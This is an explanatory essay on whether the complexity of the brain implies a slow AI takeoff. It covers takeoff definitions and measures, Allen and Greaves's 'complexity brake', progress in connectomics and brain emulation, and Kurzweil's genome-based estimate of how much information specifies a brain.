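# Complexity, subhuman AGI and the speed of AI takeoff

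## The question and the terms it uses

AI takeoff is the transition from AI below or near human ability to AI far above it. Writers on the future of AI have argued for decades about how long this transition would take. One recurring argument for a slow takeoff is that brains are too complex for anyone to reproduce their abilities all at once, so partly capable machines should appear well before human-level ones, making a sudden leap to superhuman ability unlikely. Others reply that the design of intelligence may be compact, or that training can produce complexity that no engineer has to understand. They also point to gaps between AI and human ability that have closed quickly.

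Informed people still disagreed widely about AI takeoff at the end of 2026. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that the feedback by which AI helps to improve AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Two months later, the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo compared forecasts on a podcast, reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who devised a standard test for a slow takeoff, gave a one in three chance, if nothing slows development, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

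### Timelines, AGI and superintelligence

Some of that spread comes from differences in what people mean by the terms. A timeline is how long it will be until AI reaches some stated level, and takeoff speed is how fast AI improves around that level. Even "timeline" is ambiguous. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things people may be counting down to, including the first system with some particular ability, the moment when humans drop out of AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

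Someone can hold any combination of views on when AGI will arrive and how fast takeoff will be. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* treats an early start followed by a gradual rise as a desirable scenario. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect very capable systems soon but think those systems will take a very long time to transform the world. Speed also differs from continuity. The textbook chapter *1.6 Takeoff* points out that a very fast takeoff could still follow a smooth, predictable curve, while a slow one could include surprising jumps.

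AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, has more than one definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Under such a definition, "subhuman AGI" is a contradiction. The argument from complexity needs to define AGI by range instead, as one system that can handle a very wide range of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones, however well or badly it does them. Subhuman AGI has this range but performs worse than a competent adult on many of the tasks. Human-level AI does essentially every cognitive task at least as well as a competent adult.

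Choices like these change forecasts a lot. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, was 2116. These forecasts have aged, but the medians for two similar-sounding targets were 69 years apart.

Most writers take their definition of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which applies the term to any mind that "greatly exceeds" human thinking in nearly every field people care about. Benthall (2017) quotes this definition in *Don't Fear the Reaper* and complains that it is fuzzy. The complaint is fair, because "greatly" could cover anything from a machine a little better than the best specialists to one that outthinks a whole civilization. Cotra doubts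 that anyone can define the word precisely without naming feats the machine should be able to perform.

### Intelligence explosion and recalcitrance

An intelligence explosion is self-sustaining acceleration: AI improves AI, and the improved AI does the next round faster. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. Bostrom gave it a simple form:

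$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, and *O* is optimization power, the effort that researchers and the system itself put into making the system smarter. *R* is recalcitrance, or how hard it is to improve the system further. Bostrom also defines a crossover point, after which the system supplies most of the effort.

Ordinary tools are far from that point. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, gives an example in which Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on web searches and Google makes finding things 10% faster. The company saves 0.05% of its time, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. The loop exists, but it is far too weak to notice.

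What the equation predicts depends on how *R* behaves. Benthall takes optimization power to be $\alpha I + \beta$, where $\alpha I$ is the system's own contribution and $\beta$ that of outsiders. If recalcitrance stays at a constant *k*, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha I + \beta}{k}$$

and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in a straight line with intelligence, the numerator and the denominator grow together, the rate of improvement settles towards a constant, and intelligence climbs along a straight line with no explosion at all. Bostrom expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall as AI reached human level, and so judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely. As Benthall notes, Bostrom supplied no units for any of the three quantities. The equation is a way of stating the disagreement, and nobody can settle the matter by plugging in numbers.

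### Three ways to time a takeoff

Bostrom measures takeoff as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, his book defines a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes to days, a moderate one as months or years, and a slow one as decades or centuries. Usage has changed since then. Naam counts a surge to superintelligence within a year as fast, and hardly anyone now uses "slow" to mean centuries. Current usage is closer to calling days to months fast and years to decades slow.

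In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson chose an earlier starting point for takeoff. On this measure, takeoff begins once AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020, and ends once it can readily automate the rest as well. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the switch and could complete it within a year if they prioritised it. "Automate" means that enough computing power exists to run the AI in place of everyone now doing the work. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. A one-off success such as self-driving cars could be enough to reach a 5% threshold, and by 50% the world might already have changed beyond recognition.

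The median result of Davidson's simulations is about three years, with a tenth of the runs under ten months and a tenth over twelve years. Davidson expects superintelligence less than a year after the 100% mark, so the length of takeoff in this forecast depends heavily on the starting point. People used to call this sort of forecast "slow takeoff". Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains that the label is misleading because a takeoff can be gradual and continuous but still very steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

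*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) uses economic growth as the measure instead. It calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times the fastest growth of the world economy in modern times, so even a "slow" takeoff would be an upheaval. The factor of four has some historical basis. AI Impacts looked for occasions when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long, and found only two likely cases, both before 3000 BC.

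These measures can give conflicting results for the same history. In an invented example, AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in January 2030. It reaches 100%, and human level, in January 2036, and superintelligence follows that April. Businesses and regulators are slow to adopt AI, so world output, starting from 100 in January 2030, is 109 two years later and only 150 in January 2036. Superintelligent systems then take over the work of adoption, and output reaches 320 by January 2037.

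| Measure | Result in the invented history | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: human level to superintelligence | Three months | Fast |
| Davidson: 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Six years | Slow |
| Christiano: a four-year doubling of output before a one-year doubling | Output grows 38% in the four years to January 2036, then more than doubles in a year | Fast |

Under Bostrom's original bands, three months would instead count as "moderate". Suppose that businesses adopt the same systems more eagerly, so that output rises from 115 in January 2032 to 240 in January 2036. Output then doubles within four years, so the takeoff becomes slow on Christiano's test, even though every AI system has the same abilities on the same dates as before.

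The forum post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI could progress gradually and yet barely affect the economy until it is close to transforming it. A reply to the post works out where the line between slow and fast takeoff falls in the simplest case, in which AI work substitutes perfectly for human work and world output is the sum of the two. If AI output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times human output, because the total rises from twice human output to four times. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to parity. Together with ordinary human growth, that slightly more than doubled the total, so the takeoff is barely slow. If AI output grew fivefold each year, the one-year doubling would begin when AI output was a third of human output. No four-year doubling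 would have come first, so the takeoff would be fast.

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* goes further and objects to using growth figures to measure takeoff speed. Cotra would rather measure it by how many years' worth of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, happen in each calendar year.

### The argument in steps

A 2014 forum post, *The first AI probably won’t be very smart*, and the discussion beneath it contain most of the argument from complexity in its everyday form. The post starts from the brain's 86 billion or so neurons and trillions of connections, and concludes that the first human-level AIs are unlikely to undergo an intelligence explosion. One reply adds that it is hard to imagine anyone building a superhuman AGI before a chimp-level one. In steps:

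1. Intelligence is complex.
2. Nobody can master that complexity quickly.
3. A system that has only part of it would still work, and people would notice it.
4. So subhuman AGI comes before human-level AI.
5. So takeoff is not fast.

Steps 1 and 2 bear mainly on timelines. A problem can go unsolved for a century and then be solved in a month, so a long delay doesn't imply slow progress at the end. Bostrom imagined that if programmers lacked one key insight for a long time, AI might "leapfrog from below to radically above human level" once they found it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls the idea that one insight would be enough grossly implausible, citing the many-sidedness of human intelligence and the steady progress of AI research. That may be right, but the reply assumes that the complexity comes in many pieces that researchers have to find separately, which complexity alone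 doesn't guarantee.

Difficulty and slowness may still go together for another reason. In Davidson's model, AGI that is harder to build tends to come with a slower takeoff. If AGI takes an enormous amount of computing power to train, the gap between the 20% mark and the 100% mark can be wide. Developers will also have committed much of the world's chip supply before they start to cross that gap, so they cannot cross it quickly just by buying more chips. This gives steps 1 and 2 some indirect weight, but only for someone who accepts that AGI mostly requires computing power.

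Step 3 is an assumption about how intelligence is put together. A partly built intelligence might be able to do very little, just as half a bridge carries no traffic. Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" has yet to be discovered, and that a far more powerful kind of AI will emerge suddenly once somebody finds it. If so, the unfinished versions might be too weak for anyone to take as a warning.

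The argument is weakest between steps 4 and 5. Step 4 gives the order of events, but step 5 is about how long they take, which the order doesn't determine. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepts a subhuman stage and still expects an explosion. In a passage that Reducing Suffering quotes, he predicts a "semi-hard takeoff" of a few years from slightly subhuman general intelligence to massively superhuman. The person who made the chimp remark conceded that it leaves an intelligence explosion possible and excludes only one that happens over a weekend. Strictly, it doesn't exclude that either, since the chimp-level stage might last only a weekend.

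Step 5 also depends on the premise that the subhuman stage lasts for years and that progress does not speed up sharply at the end of it. Christiano expects weaker systems to transform the world before the strongest ones exist, and a commenter on *Superintelligence 6* suspects that developers will have used up the easy gains, such as buying more hardware or having the machine read the whole internet, well before AI reaches human level. These reasons for the premise concern economics and engineering, and someone could accept them while thinking that intelligence is quite simple.

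### Four meanings of "complexity"

"Complex" in step 1 can mean several things. It can refer to how much work scientists must do to find out how a brain operates. It can refer to description length, the amount of information, in bits or bytes, needed to specify a design. Computer scientists use "computational complexity" for how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. And people often mean that intelligence has many separate parts, each of which somebody would have to build, rather than one compact learning algorithm that produces most of it.

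These can easily differ. A commenter on *The first AI probably won't be very smart* mentions the Towers of Hanoi, the puzzle of moving a stack of discs between pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A complete description of the solution fits in a few lines that a child can follow, but each extra disc doubles the computation. With 64 discs, at one move a second, the job would take more than 500 billion years. Anyone can buy a readout of their own genome, but biologists still find most of it close to unreadable. The genome also doesn't describe a finished brain. Another commenter describes it as source code for "the robot that builds your brain". A third observes that the best builders of racing engines may know very little of the chemistry and thermodynamics that explain why their engines run.

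Different meanings of "complexity" could support different steps. The difficulty of understanding brains supports step 2 only if the people who build AI have to understand what they are building. A long description would mean that somebody, or some training process, has a lot to find. Computational complexity matters more to how far above human level a machine could get, because a problem that takes twice as much computation with each added element soon becomes too hard even for a very clever machine. The number of parts matters to step 3, because a system with only some of many parts may well be useful, while a system that lacks a single essential core may do very little.

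Recalcitrance sets the speed in Bostrom's equation, and none of the four is the same thing as recalcitrance. Complexity of any kind slows a takeoff only if it makes AI harder to improve around and above human level. Difficulties that researchers overcome before AI reaches that level only delay the takeoff's start.

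## The difficulty of understanding a brain

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that nobody would soon build a machine as intelligent as a person, because nobody would soon understand the brain. Their essay, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, responded to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machine intelligence to surpass human abilities, an event known as the "singularity", in about 2045. Kurzweil had extrapolated from a "law of accelerating returns", which holds that information technology improves exponentially. Allen and Greaves objected that such laws only extrapolate past rates of progress and "will work until they don't".

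### The complexity brake

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) breaks the essay into steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. To get the software, developers must understand the brain scientifically, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch.
3. Scientists will not understand the brain by 2045, because a "complexity brake" slows them down.
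4. Duplicating a brain also requires knowing how its parts behave, and scientists know little about that.
5. AI research is a long way from building an equivalent from scratch, and the same brake slows it.
6. So human-level AI will not arrive by 2045.

Allen and Greaves describe a "complexity brake" across the natural sciences: the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. In a passage quoted in the blog post *The Complexity Brake*, they contrast brains with computers. A computer has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, whereas evolution and the environment have refined each circuit in a brain separately. Understanding the brain's structure is therefore "getting harder as we learn more".

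On an Allen Institute podcast, the neuroscientist Stephen Smith estimates that a human brain has between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the junctions where neurons signal to one another, each with something like 100,000 molecular switches. Scientific American's *Modular complexity and reverse engineering the brain* reports a calculation by another neuroscientist, Christof Koch, that working through the possible interactions among the 2 million neurons of a visual cortex would take about 10 million years, even if analysis speeds up as computer chips have.

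Koch also saw a way to make the problem easier. If the brain consists of modules, according to Scientific American, researchers need only work out the interactions inside each module and then those between modules. There are 499,500 pairs to check among 1,000 parts. If the parts are divided into ten modules of 100, there are 49,500 pairs inside the modules and 45 pairs of modules, about a tenth as many in total. The reduction is much larger for interactions among three or more parts. But nobody has established how to divide a brain into modules, or how many there are.

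Allen and Greaves compare duplicating a brain with simulating a bird in flight. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their remark that "simply having a complete diagram of bird anatomy isn't sufficient". A programmer would also need to know how the muscles, feathers and nerves work together in moving air.

### Testing the steps

The claim that hardware is not enough has held up well. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that simulating a mouse brain with very simple model neurons takes about 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second, which a single modern AI chip can manage, and one or two terabytes of memory, which requires several chips. Researchers have also run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain on large clusters of chips. These runs tested the computing systems with greatly simplified neurons and did not produce a mind,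 and nobody knows what values to give the simulation's parameters.

The list of three ways to get the software is complete only because "from scratch" covers everything the other two leave out. The essay therefore depends on the claim that all three need the same scientific knowledge. Allen and Greaves say explicitly, in a passage reproduced in the notes *Existential risk from AI*, that without a deep understanding of cognition "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity". This is a much stronger claim than saying brains are hard to understand, and the essay gives much less support for it.

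It is also debatable whether understanding gets harder as it grows. One commenter on *The Complexity Brake* points out that the world looked hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. Another replies that Newton exposed complexity nobody had suspected. Both can be right, since scientists can find compact laws while uncovering more unanswered questions. The laws may be enough for someone trying to build something.

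AI Impacts objects that Allen and Greaves offer no measure of how fast brain science or AI research is moving. Without one, we can't estimate a completion date from the claims that progress has been slow and that much work remains. Suppose that in the fifty years to 2011, brain science had completed 1% of the work needed to understand the brain. At a constant pace it would need nearly 5,000 more years, but if its total progress doubled every five years, it would finish in about 2044, just before Kurzweil's deadline.

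Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of tracing one neuron and its connections fell from $16,500 in the first complete map, which was of a worm, to roughly $100 in recent work on fish. Instruments can now record data from living neurons about a hundred times faster than in 2008. These figures measure data collection, but nobody has a comparable figure for understanding.

### Does anyone need to understand the brain?

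Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book whose title Allen's essay plays on. He compared technology to a gas, in which each particle moves unpredictably but the whole obeys precise laws. He also argued that the brain's design must be far simpler than the finished brain, because it has to fit in the genome. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), which sides with Allen, reprints the main points of Kurzweil's reply.

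Kurzweil conceded that researchers must learn in detail how each type of neuron works, and then how the brain's functional modules connect. AI developers would borrow methods from those findings. The disagreement so far is about how much there is to learn. But Kurzweil added that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight" into how the brain does similar things. This is a stronger objection to the essay than the rest of his reply, because it challenges the assumption that AI developers have to wait for neuroscientists.

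Cannon (2011) argues in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that even people who want to copy a brain don't have to understand it, just as a photocopier can reproduce a page in a language its operator cannot read. According to Cannon, a sufficiently detailed scan of a brain would think when run on a computer, provided that thought depends on the brain's pattern and not its material. Cannon accepts that the scan must capture activity as well as structure, and suggests that functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow in living brains, might capture the activity.

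That suggestion fails, at least with present scanners. Zanichelli and colleagues note that such imaging cannot pick out single neurons or their individual electrical pulses. The methods that show every synapse work only on dead tissue. No one knows which details a copy can safely leave out, either. Cannon is right that copying a brain doesn't require a theory of cognition. But it does require knowing how neurons behave and which of their features matter, and Allen and Greaves were right that this knowledge was missing.

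### How far mapping has come

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

The first connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, took 15 years of tracing by hand and combined slices from several worms. The first map of a whole adult fruit fly brain appeared in 2024 and was the work of 287 researchers, according to Popular Science's *Scientists mapped every neuron of an adult animal’s brain*. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest yet by number of neurons, but a human brain has about 500,000 times as many.

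| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Examples of simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Whole nervous system (1986), with about 5,000 chemical synapses | 136 neurons steering a virtual body in zigzags |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain photographed, corrections under way | Single circuits, such as the one that holds the eyes steady |
| Fruit fly | Over 166,000, including the nerve cord | Whole male nervous system (2026), with 125 million connections | Whole-brain models that predict activity in feeding and grooming circuits |
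| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex (2025), with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | Pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, with 104 of some 16,000 cells fully checked | Large tests with simplified neurons |

The mouse sample is about 0.2% of a mouse brain, and people have checked only a small fraction of its neurons. Storing images of a whole mouse brain at comparable detail would take about an exabyte, or a million terabytes, and a human brain would take more than 2,000 times as much.

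Simulation is further behind than mapping. Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original. A language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably make up a memory. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain the writer's memory of the event, or report that there was none.

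By that standard, nobody has emulated any animal, despite some striking announcements in 2026. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* covers the best known. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, connected a model of over 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body, which then produced several behaviours. The company's announcement, reposted as Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, says an earlier version of the model, without a body, predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy.

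Two weeks later the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues showed that a virtual fly can walk without a fly's brain. As The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* recounts, they connected a simulated worm's nervous system, with about 300 neurons, to a virtual fly. They used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked, although worms have no legs. Eon had used the same kind of training to join its components, so its virtual fly's walking might owe more to the training than to the fly's wiring. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 emulation report, conceded that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

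The release of the male fly's connectome prompted another round of demonstrations, with videos of virtual flies playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, running the shooting game Doom and controlling a robot. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined the methods and found that most of the demonstrations with available source code did not cover the whole path from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained on a single song, made little use of what it saw and could not play other songs.

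### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

Wiring sometimes reveals function. Mineault's example is a ring of neurons in the fly's brain that works as a compass. As the fly turns, activity moves round the ring and tracks its heading. In a 2024 model of the fly's brain by Shiu and colleagues, all neurons had identical properties, and the strength of each connection was its number of synapses multiplied by a single constant, which the researchers tuned by trial and error. Even this crude model could produce simple behaviours. But flies are a favourable case, because their wiring varies little between individuals, whereas learning shapes more of what a mammal's cortex does.

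A brain's wiring diagram, or connectome, usually leaves out too much to explain how the brain works. It amounts to a table of the number of synapses from each neuron to each other neuron. As Mineault explains, the table doesn't contain the strength or delay of each synapse, or how much input a neuron needs before it fires. The forum post *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* describes a circuit that flies use to detect motion. Researchers had two competing models of it, and a 2017 map did not show which was correct, even though it recorded which synapses excite and which inhibit.

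Neurons also communicate outside the wiring. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can spread beyond a single synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated neurons in the worm's head with light and tracked the signals between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, partly because of this chemical signalling. No simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides yet.

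Modellers could fill gaps in a brain model by recording a living brain and adjusting the model until its activity matched the recording. But nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and the best attempts cover about half of a worm's and perhaps 80% of a young zebrafish's. Recordings and wiring diagrams also rarely come from the same animal, which matters because 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ even between worms of the same age and sex. Januszewski and Jain describe a preliminary dataset that combines both for a single zebrafish. Even with good recordings, many different settings of a model can produce the same activity, so researchers also have to stimulate neurons and see what changes.

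Predicting brain activity without modeling the biology still requires a lot of data. One group trained ordinary neural networks to predict worm brain activity from recordings of 284 worms. The networks could predict about 20 seconds ahead. If the trend the group found holds, predicting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

### The essay fifteen years later

Allen and Greaves were largely right about brain science. Forty years after the first worm connectome, no model reproduces everything a worm does. But this is weaker evidence than it seems for a complexity brake, in which each advance makes the next one harder. A field can also progress slowly because few people work on it, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

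Allen and Greaves were largely wrong about AI. A 2011 forum discussion, *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, cites one of their essay's examples of an inference that AI could not then make, that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. Chatbots have made inferences like that for years, and nobody had to work out how people make them. Developers choose a network's layout and supply examples and a way of scoring its answers. An automatic procedure then adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the scores. Developers know a great deal about training but very little about cognition. The bird comparison fits this history better than Allen and Greaves intended, because engineers who had learned some aerodynamics built aeroplanes long before anyone could simulate a bird.

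The essay's premise that AI software has to wait for a scientific understanding of cognition is false, because trained networks have succeeded without one. Networks could still stall short of human level, and a theory of cognition could turn out to be necessary to reach it. But that claim would need its own argument, because the essay's reason for expecting it was this false premise.

The other premises still hold. Hardware is not enough without software, brains are very hard to understand, and copying one requires knowledge that nobody has. These premises make brain emulation an unlikely route to human-level AI in the near future, but they are little evidence about takeoff speed, since Allen and Greaves were arguing about a date. They described science as slow laboratory work broken by "unpredictable flashes of insight", which is even compatible with the sudden leap that Bostrom imagined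 once programmers find a missing idea.

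## How much information specifies a brain

Kurzweil had been making his argument from the genome for years before he used it against Allen and Greaves. In it, he quantifies the brain's complexity by its description length, which is the size of the shortest set of instructions that would produce a brain.

### Description length

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard definition, which goes back to the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The complexity of a string of bits *x* is

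$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}$$

where *U* is a general-purpose computer, *p* is a program that makes it print *x* and stop, and |*p*| is the program's length in bits. A million repetitions of "01" have a tiny description length, because a one-line program prints them. The record of a million coin tosses almost always needs about a million bits. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program even ten bits shorter than itself.

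The answer also depends on the computer. Switching computers changes any description length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. This difference is negligible for very long strings, but it could matter for a brain, because the "computer" that runs a genome is a living egg cell, and a program that imitates one could be long.

### The arithmetic

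The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so takes two bits, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or roughly 800 megabytes. Kurzweil reduces this by removing repetition. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he arrives at 23 million bytes, which is smaller than Microsoft Word. His *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) gives 30 to 100 million bytes. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, the biologist PZ Myers quotes a third estimate, from a 2010 talk, of 50 million bytes, of which about half, or a million lines of code, is for the brain.

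The argument is stronger without these compressed figures, which differ by a factor of more than four. Even 800 megabytes is very little information for specifying a brain, and Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, call it a vast overestimate of the genome's contribution, because only a small fraction of the bases encode genes and not all genes are active in the brain. Genome length is only a loose upper bound anyway, since the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as long as ours.

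Listing a brain's connections takes far more space than the genome has. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) assumes about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, so identifying the target of one connection takes log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>11</sup>), or about 37 bits. Listing 10<sup>14</sup> connections then takes 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or about 460 terabytes, which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zheng and Meister instead count the strengths of the connections, at 5 bits each, and still get more than 50 terabytes.

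A roundworm's genome is large enough to list every connection between its neurons. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, calculate that a full table of the connections among its 302 neurons would take about 90,000 bits, and its genome has room for 200 million. The human genome is too small for such a table and can only hold rules. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is a very short rule that wires up a grid of any size. The human retina has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and a neuron's type determines what it connects to, so a change to a single gene can alter the circuit in thousands of places.

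The argument puts an upper limit on how much information is in the brain design a person is born with, but it doesn't offer a way to work out that design from the genome. Kurzweil said so himself after Myers attacked the 2010 talk. He explained that he had raised the genome to answer people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code, and that he expected researchers to learn how the brain works by studying brains.

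### What the genome leaves out

Myers calls Kurzweil's premise "utterly false". He describes the genome as a collection of molecular tools with some conditional logic, and says the brain comes out of the interactions of a few hundred billion cells. One example is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's compression would reduce to about 12 bytes. Biologists had to find out by experiment how RHEB affects other proteins, because nobody could have deduced it from those 12 bytes. Myers added that scientists could not even predict a protein's folded shape from its sequence. AI systems such as AlphaFold have since learned to do that for most proteins, although knowing the shape still leaves much of what a protein does unexplained.

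All this shows that development is hard to understand and compute. It doesn't change the upper limit on how much information is needed to specify a brain, because a description can be short even if nobody can work out what it produces.

A second post, *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (Myers, 2010), does dispute the ceiling. Myers argues that a seed of information can start a process to which later interactions keep adding information, so the size of the seed doesn't limit the result. For instance, we can't learn how much information went into the operating systems and games that run on an Intel processor by counting its transistors.

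The example works because programmers wrote those games and brought them in from outside. Interactions among parts that are already specified are different. Anyone with the starting state and the rules could rerun them, so they add nothing to the description length. The corrected argument looks like this:

$$K(\text{brain}) \le |G| + |M| + |E| + c$$

*G* is the genome. *M* is a description of the machinery that reads it, meaning the egg cell and the relevant physics and chemistry. *E* is the information that arrives from outside during development, and *c* is the small amount of extra information needed to combine them. Kurzweil counted only *G*, so Myers was right that something was missing, and the disagreement is about how big *M* and *E* are.

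Myers is also correct in another reasonable sense of "information". Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games from only the rules and its own practice. The rules and the learning procedure are both short, so by Kolmogorov's measure the trained network contains hardly any more information than they do. Yet the network is large and plays better than any human. Finzi and colleagues propose a separate measure, "epiplexity", for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract. Computation can increase epiplexity, so development may create a great deal of information in this sense.

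As for *M*, *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) compares the genome to a recipe, which doesn't have to explain the chemistry of baking. Protein folding, membrane tension and the tendency of cells to organise themselves account for much of development, and the genome only has to steer them. The egg also contributes proteins and chemical marks on its DNA, but the previous generation's genome directed the making of both, so they probably add little to the total.

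The laws of physics can also be stated briefly, but simulating an embryo with them would take an enormous amount of computation. An engineer with a computer but no egg cell must either run that simulation or find other rules that produce the same result, and nobody knows how long those rules would be. This is a real weakness in Kurzweil's estimate of a million lines of code, because those lines would be in a language that only a living cell can run.

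Chance also shapes the brain. Myers points out that every pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, is unique, and that the genome doesn't specify the differences. *Lost in translation* concludes that, because the genome holds too little information, much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone. Neither point raises the upper limit on the information needed to specify a brain's design. Recording all the chance differences in one person's brain would take a lot of space, but designing a working brain doesn't require that record.

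### What arrives from outside

The neurologist Steven Novella agreed more with Myers than with Kurzweil. In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), he objects that no brain exists before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual input, depth perception needs two working eyes, and the language areas need exposure to language, so Kurzweil's limit doesn't describe any actual brain.

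A brain can need an input to develop without taking much information from it. Zheng and Meister discuss kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and whose visual cortex partly rewired itself as a result. Edges normally occur at all angles across 180 degrees, but the kittens saw only about 40 degrees of that range. Learning that restriction perfectly takes log<sub>2</sub>(180/40), or about 2 bits.

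Zheng and Meister also estimate the most a person could learn in a lifetime. Across many tasks, people take in or act on information at around 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, types ten characters a second, and English carries about one bit per character because so much of it is predictable. Someone who learned at that rate day and night for 100 years would acquire 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits, which is under 4 gigabytes. Adding the whole genome brings the total to less than 5 gigabytes.

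This second ceiling is much less certain than the first. It is based on what people can report or act on, but the optic nerve can carry up to about 100 megabits a second. If the brain's wiring absorbs patterns from that stream without our noticing, the true figure could be far higher. Zheng and Meister reply that nobody has proposed a convincing way for this to happen. Their main evidence is the kittens, but that covers only one statistic, the angles of edges, out of everything an animal learns by looking.

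Learned information matters less to Kurzweil's argument than it might seem, because he was estimating the size of a design that can learn. A machine built to this design could get the information from experience, as a child does.

Novella's other objection is harder to answer with arithmetic. Kurzweil had cited the cerebellum, which helps with skills such as catching a ball, as further evidence of a simple design because it repeats one module of four neuron types about ten billion times. Novella replied that the brain's modules are "not simply repeated", because each copy has its own meaningful connections to other regions and to the body. If each connection had to be specified separately, the description would be long. The design can be short only if compact rules can produce connections that are both varied and useful.

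### The genomic bottleneck

Zador calls the mismatch between a small genome and a large brain the "genomic bottleneck". Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours of birth, so some compact set of wiring rules must produce circuits that work with little or no practice. Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether a similarly compact set of rules could specify the wiring of an artificial network.

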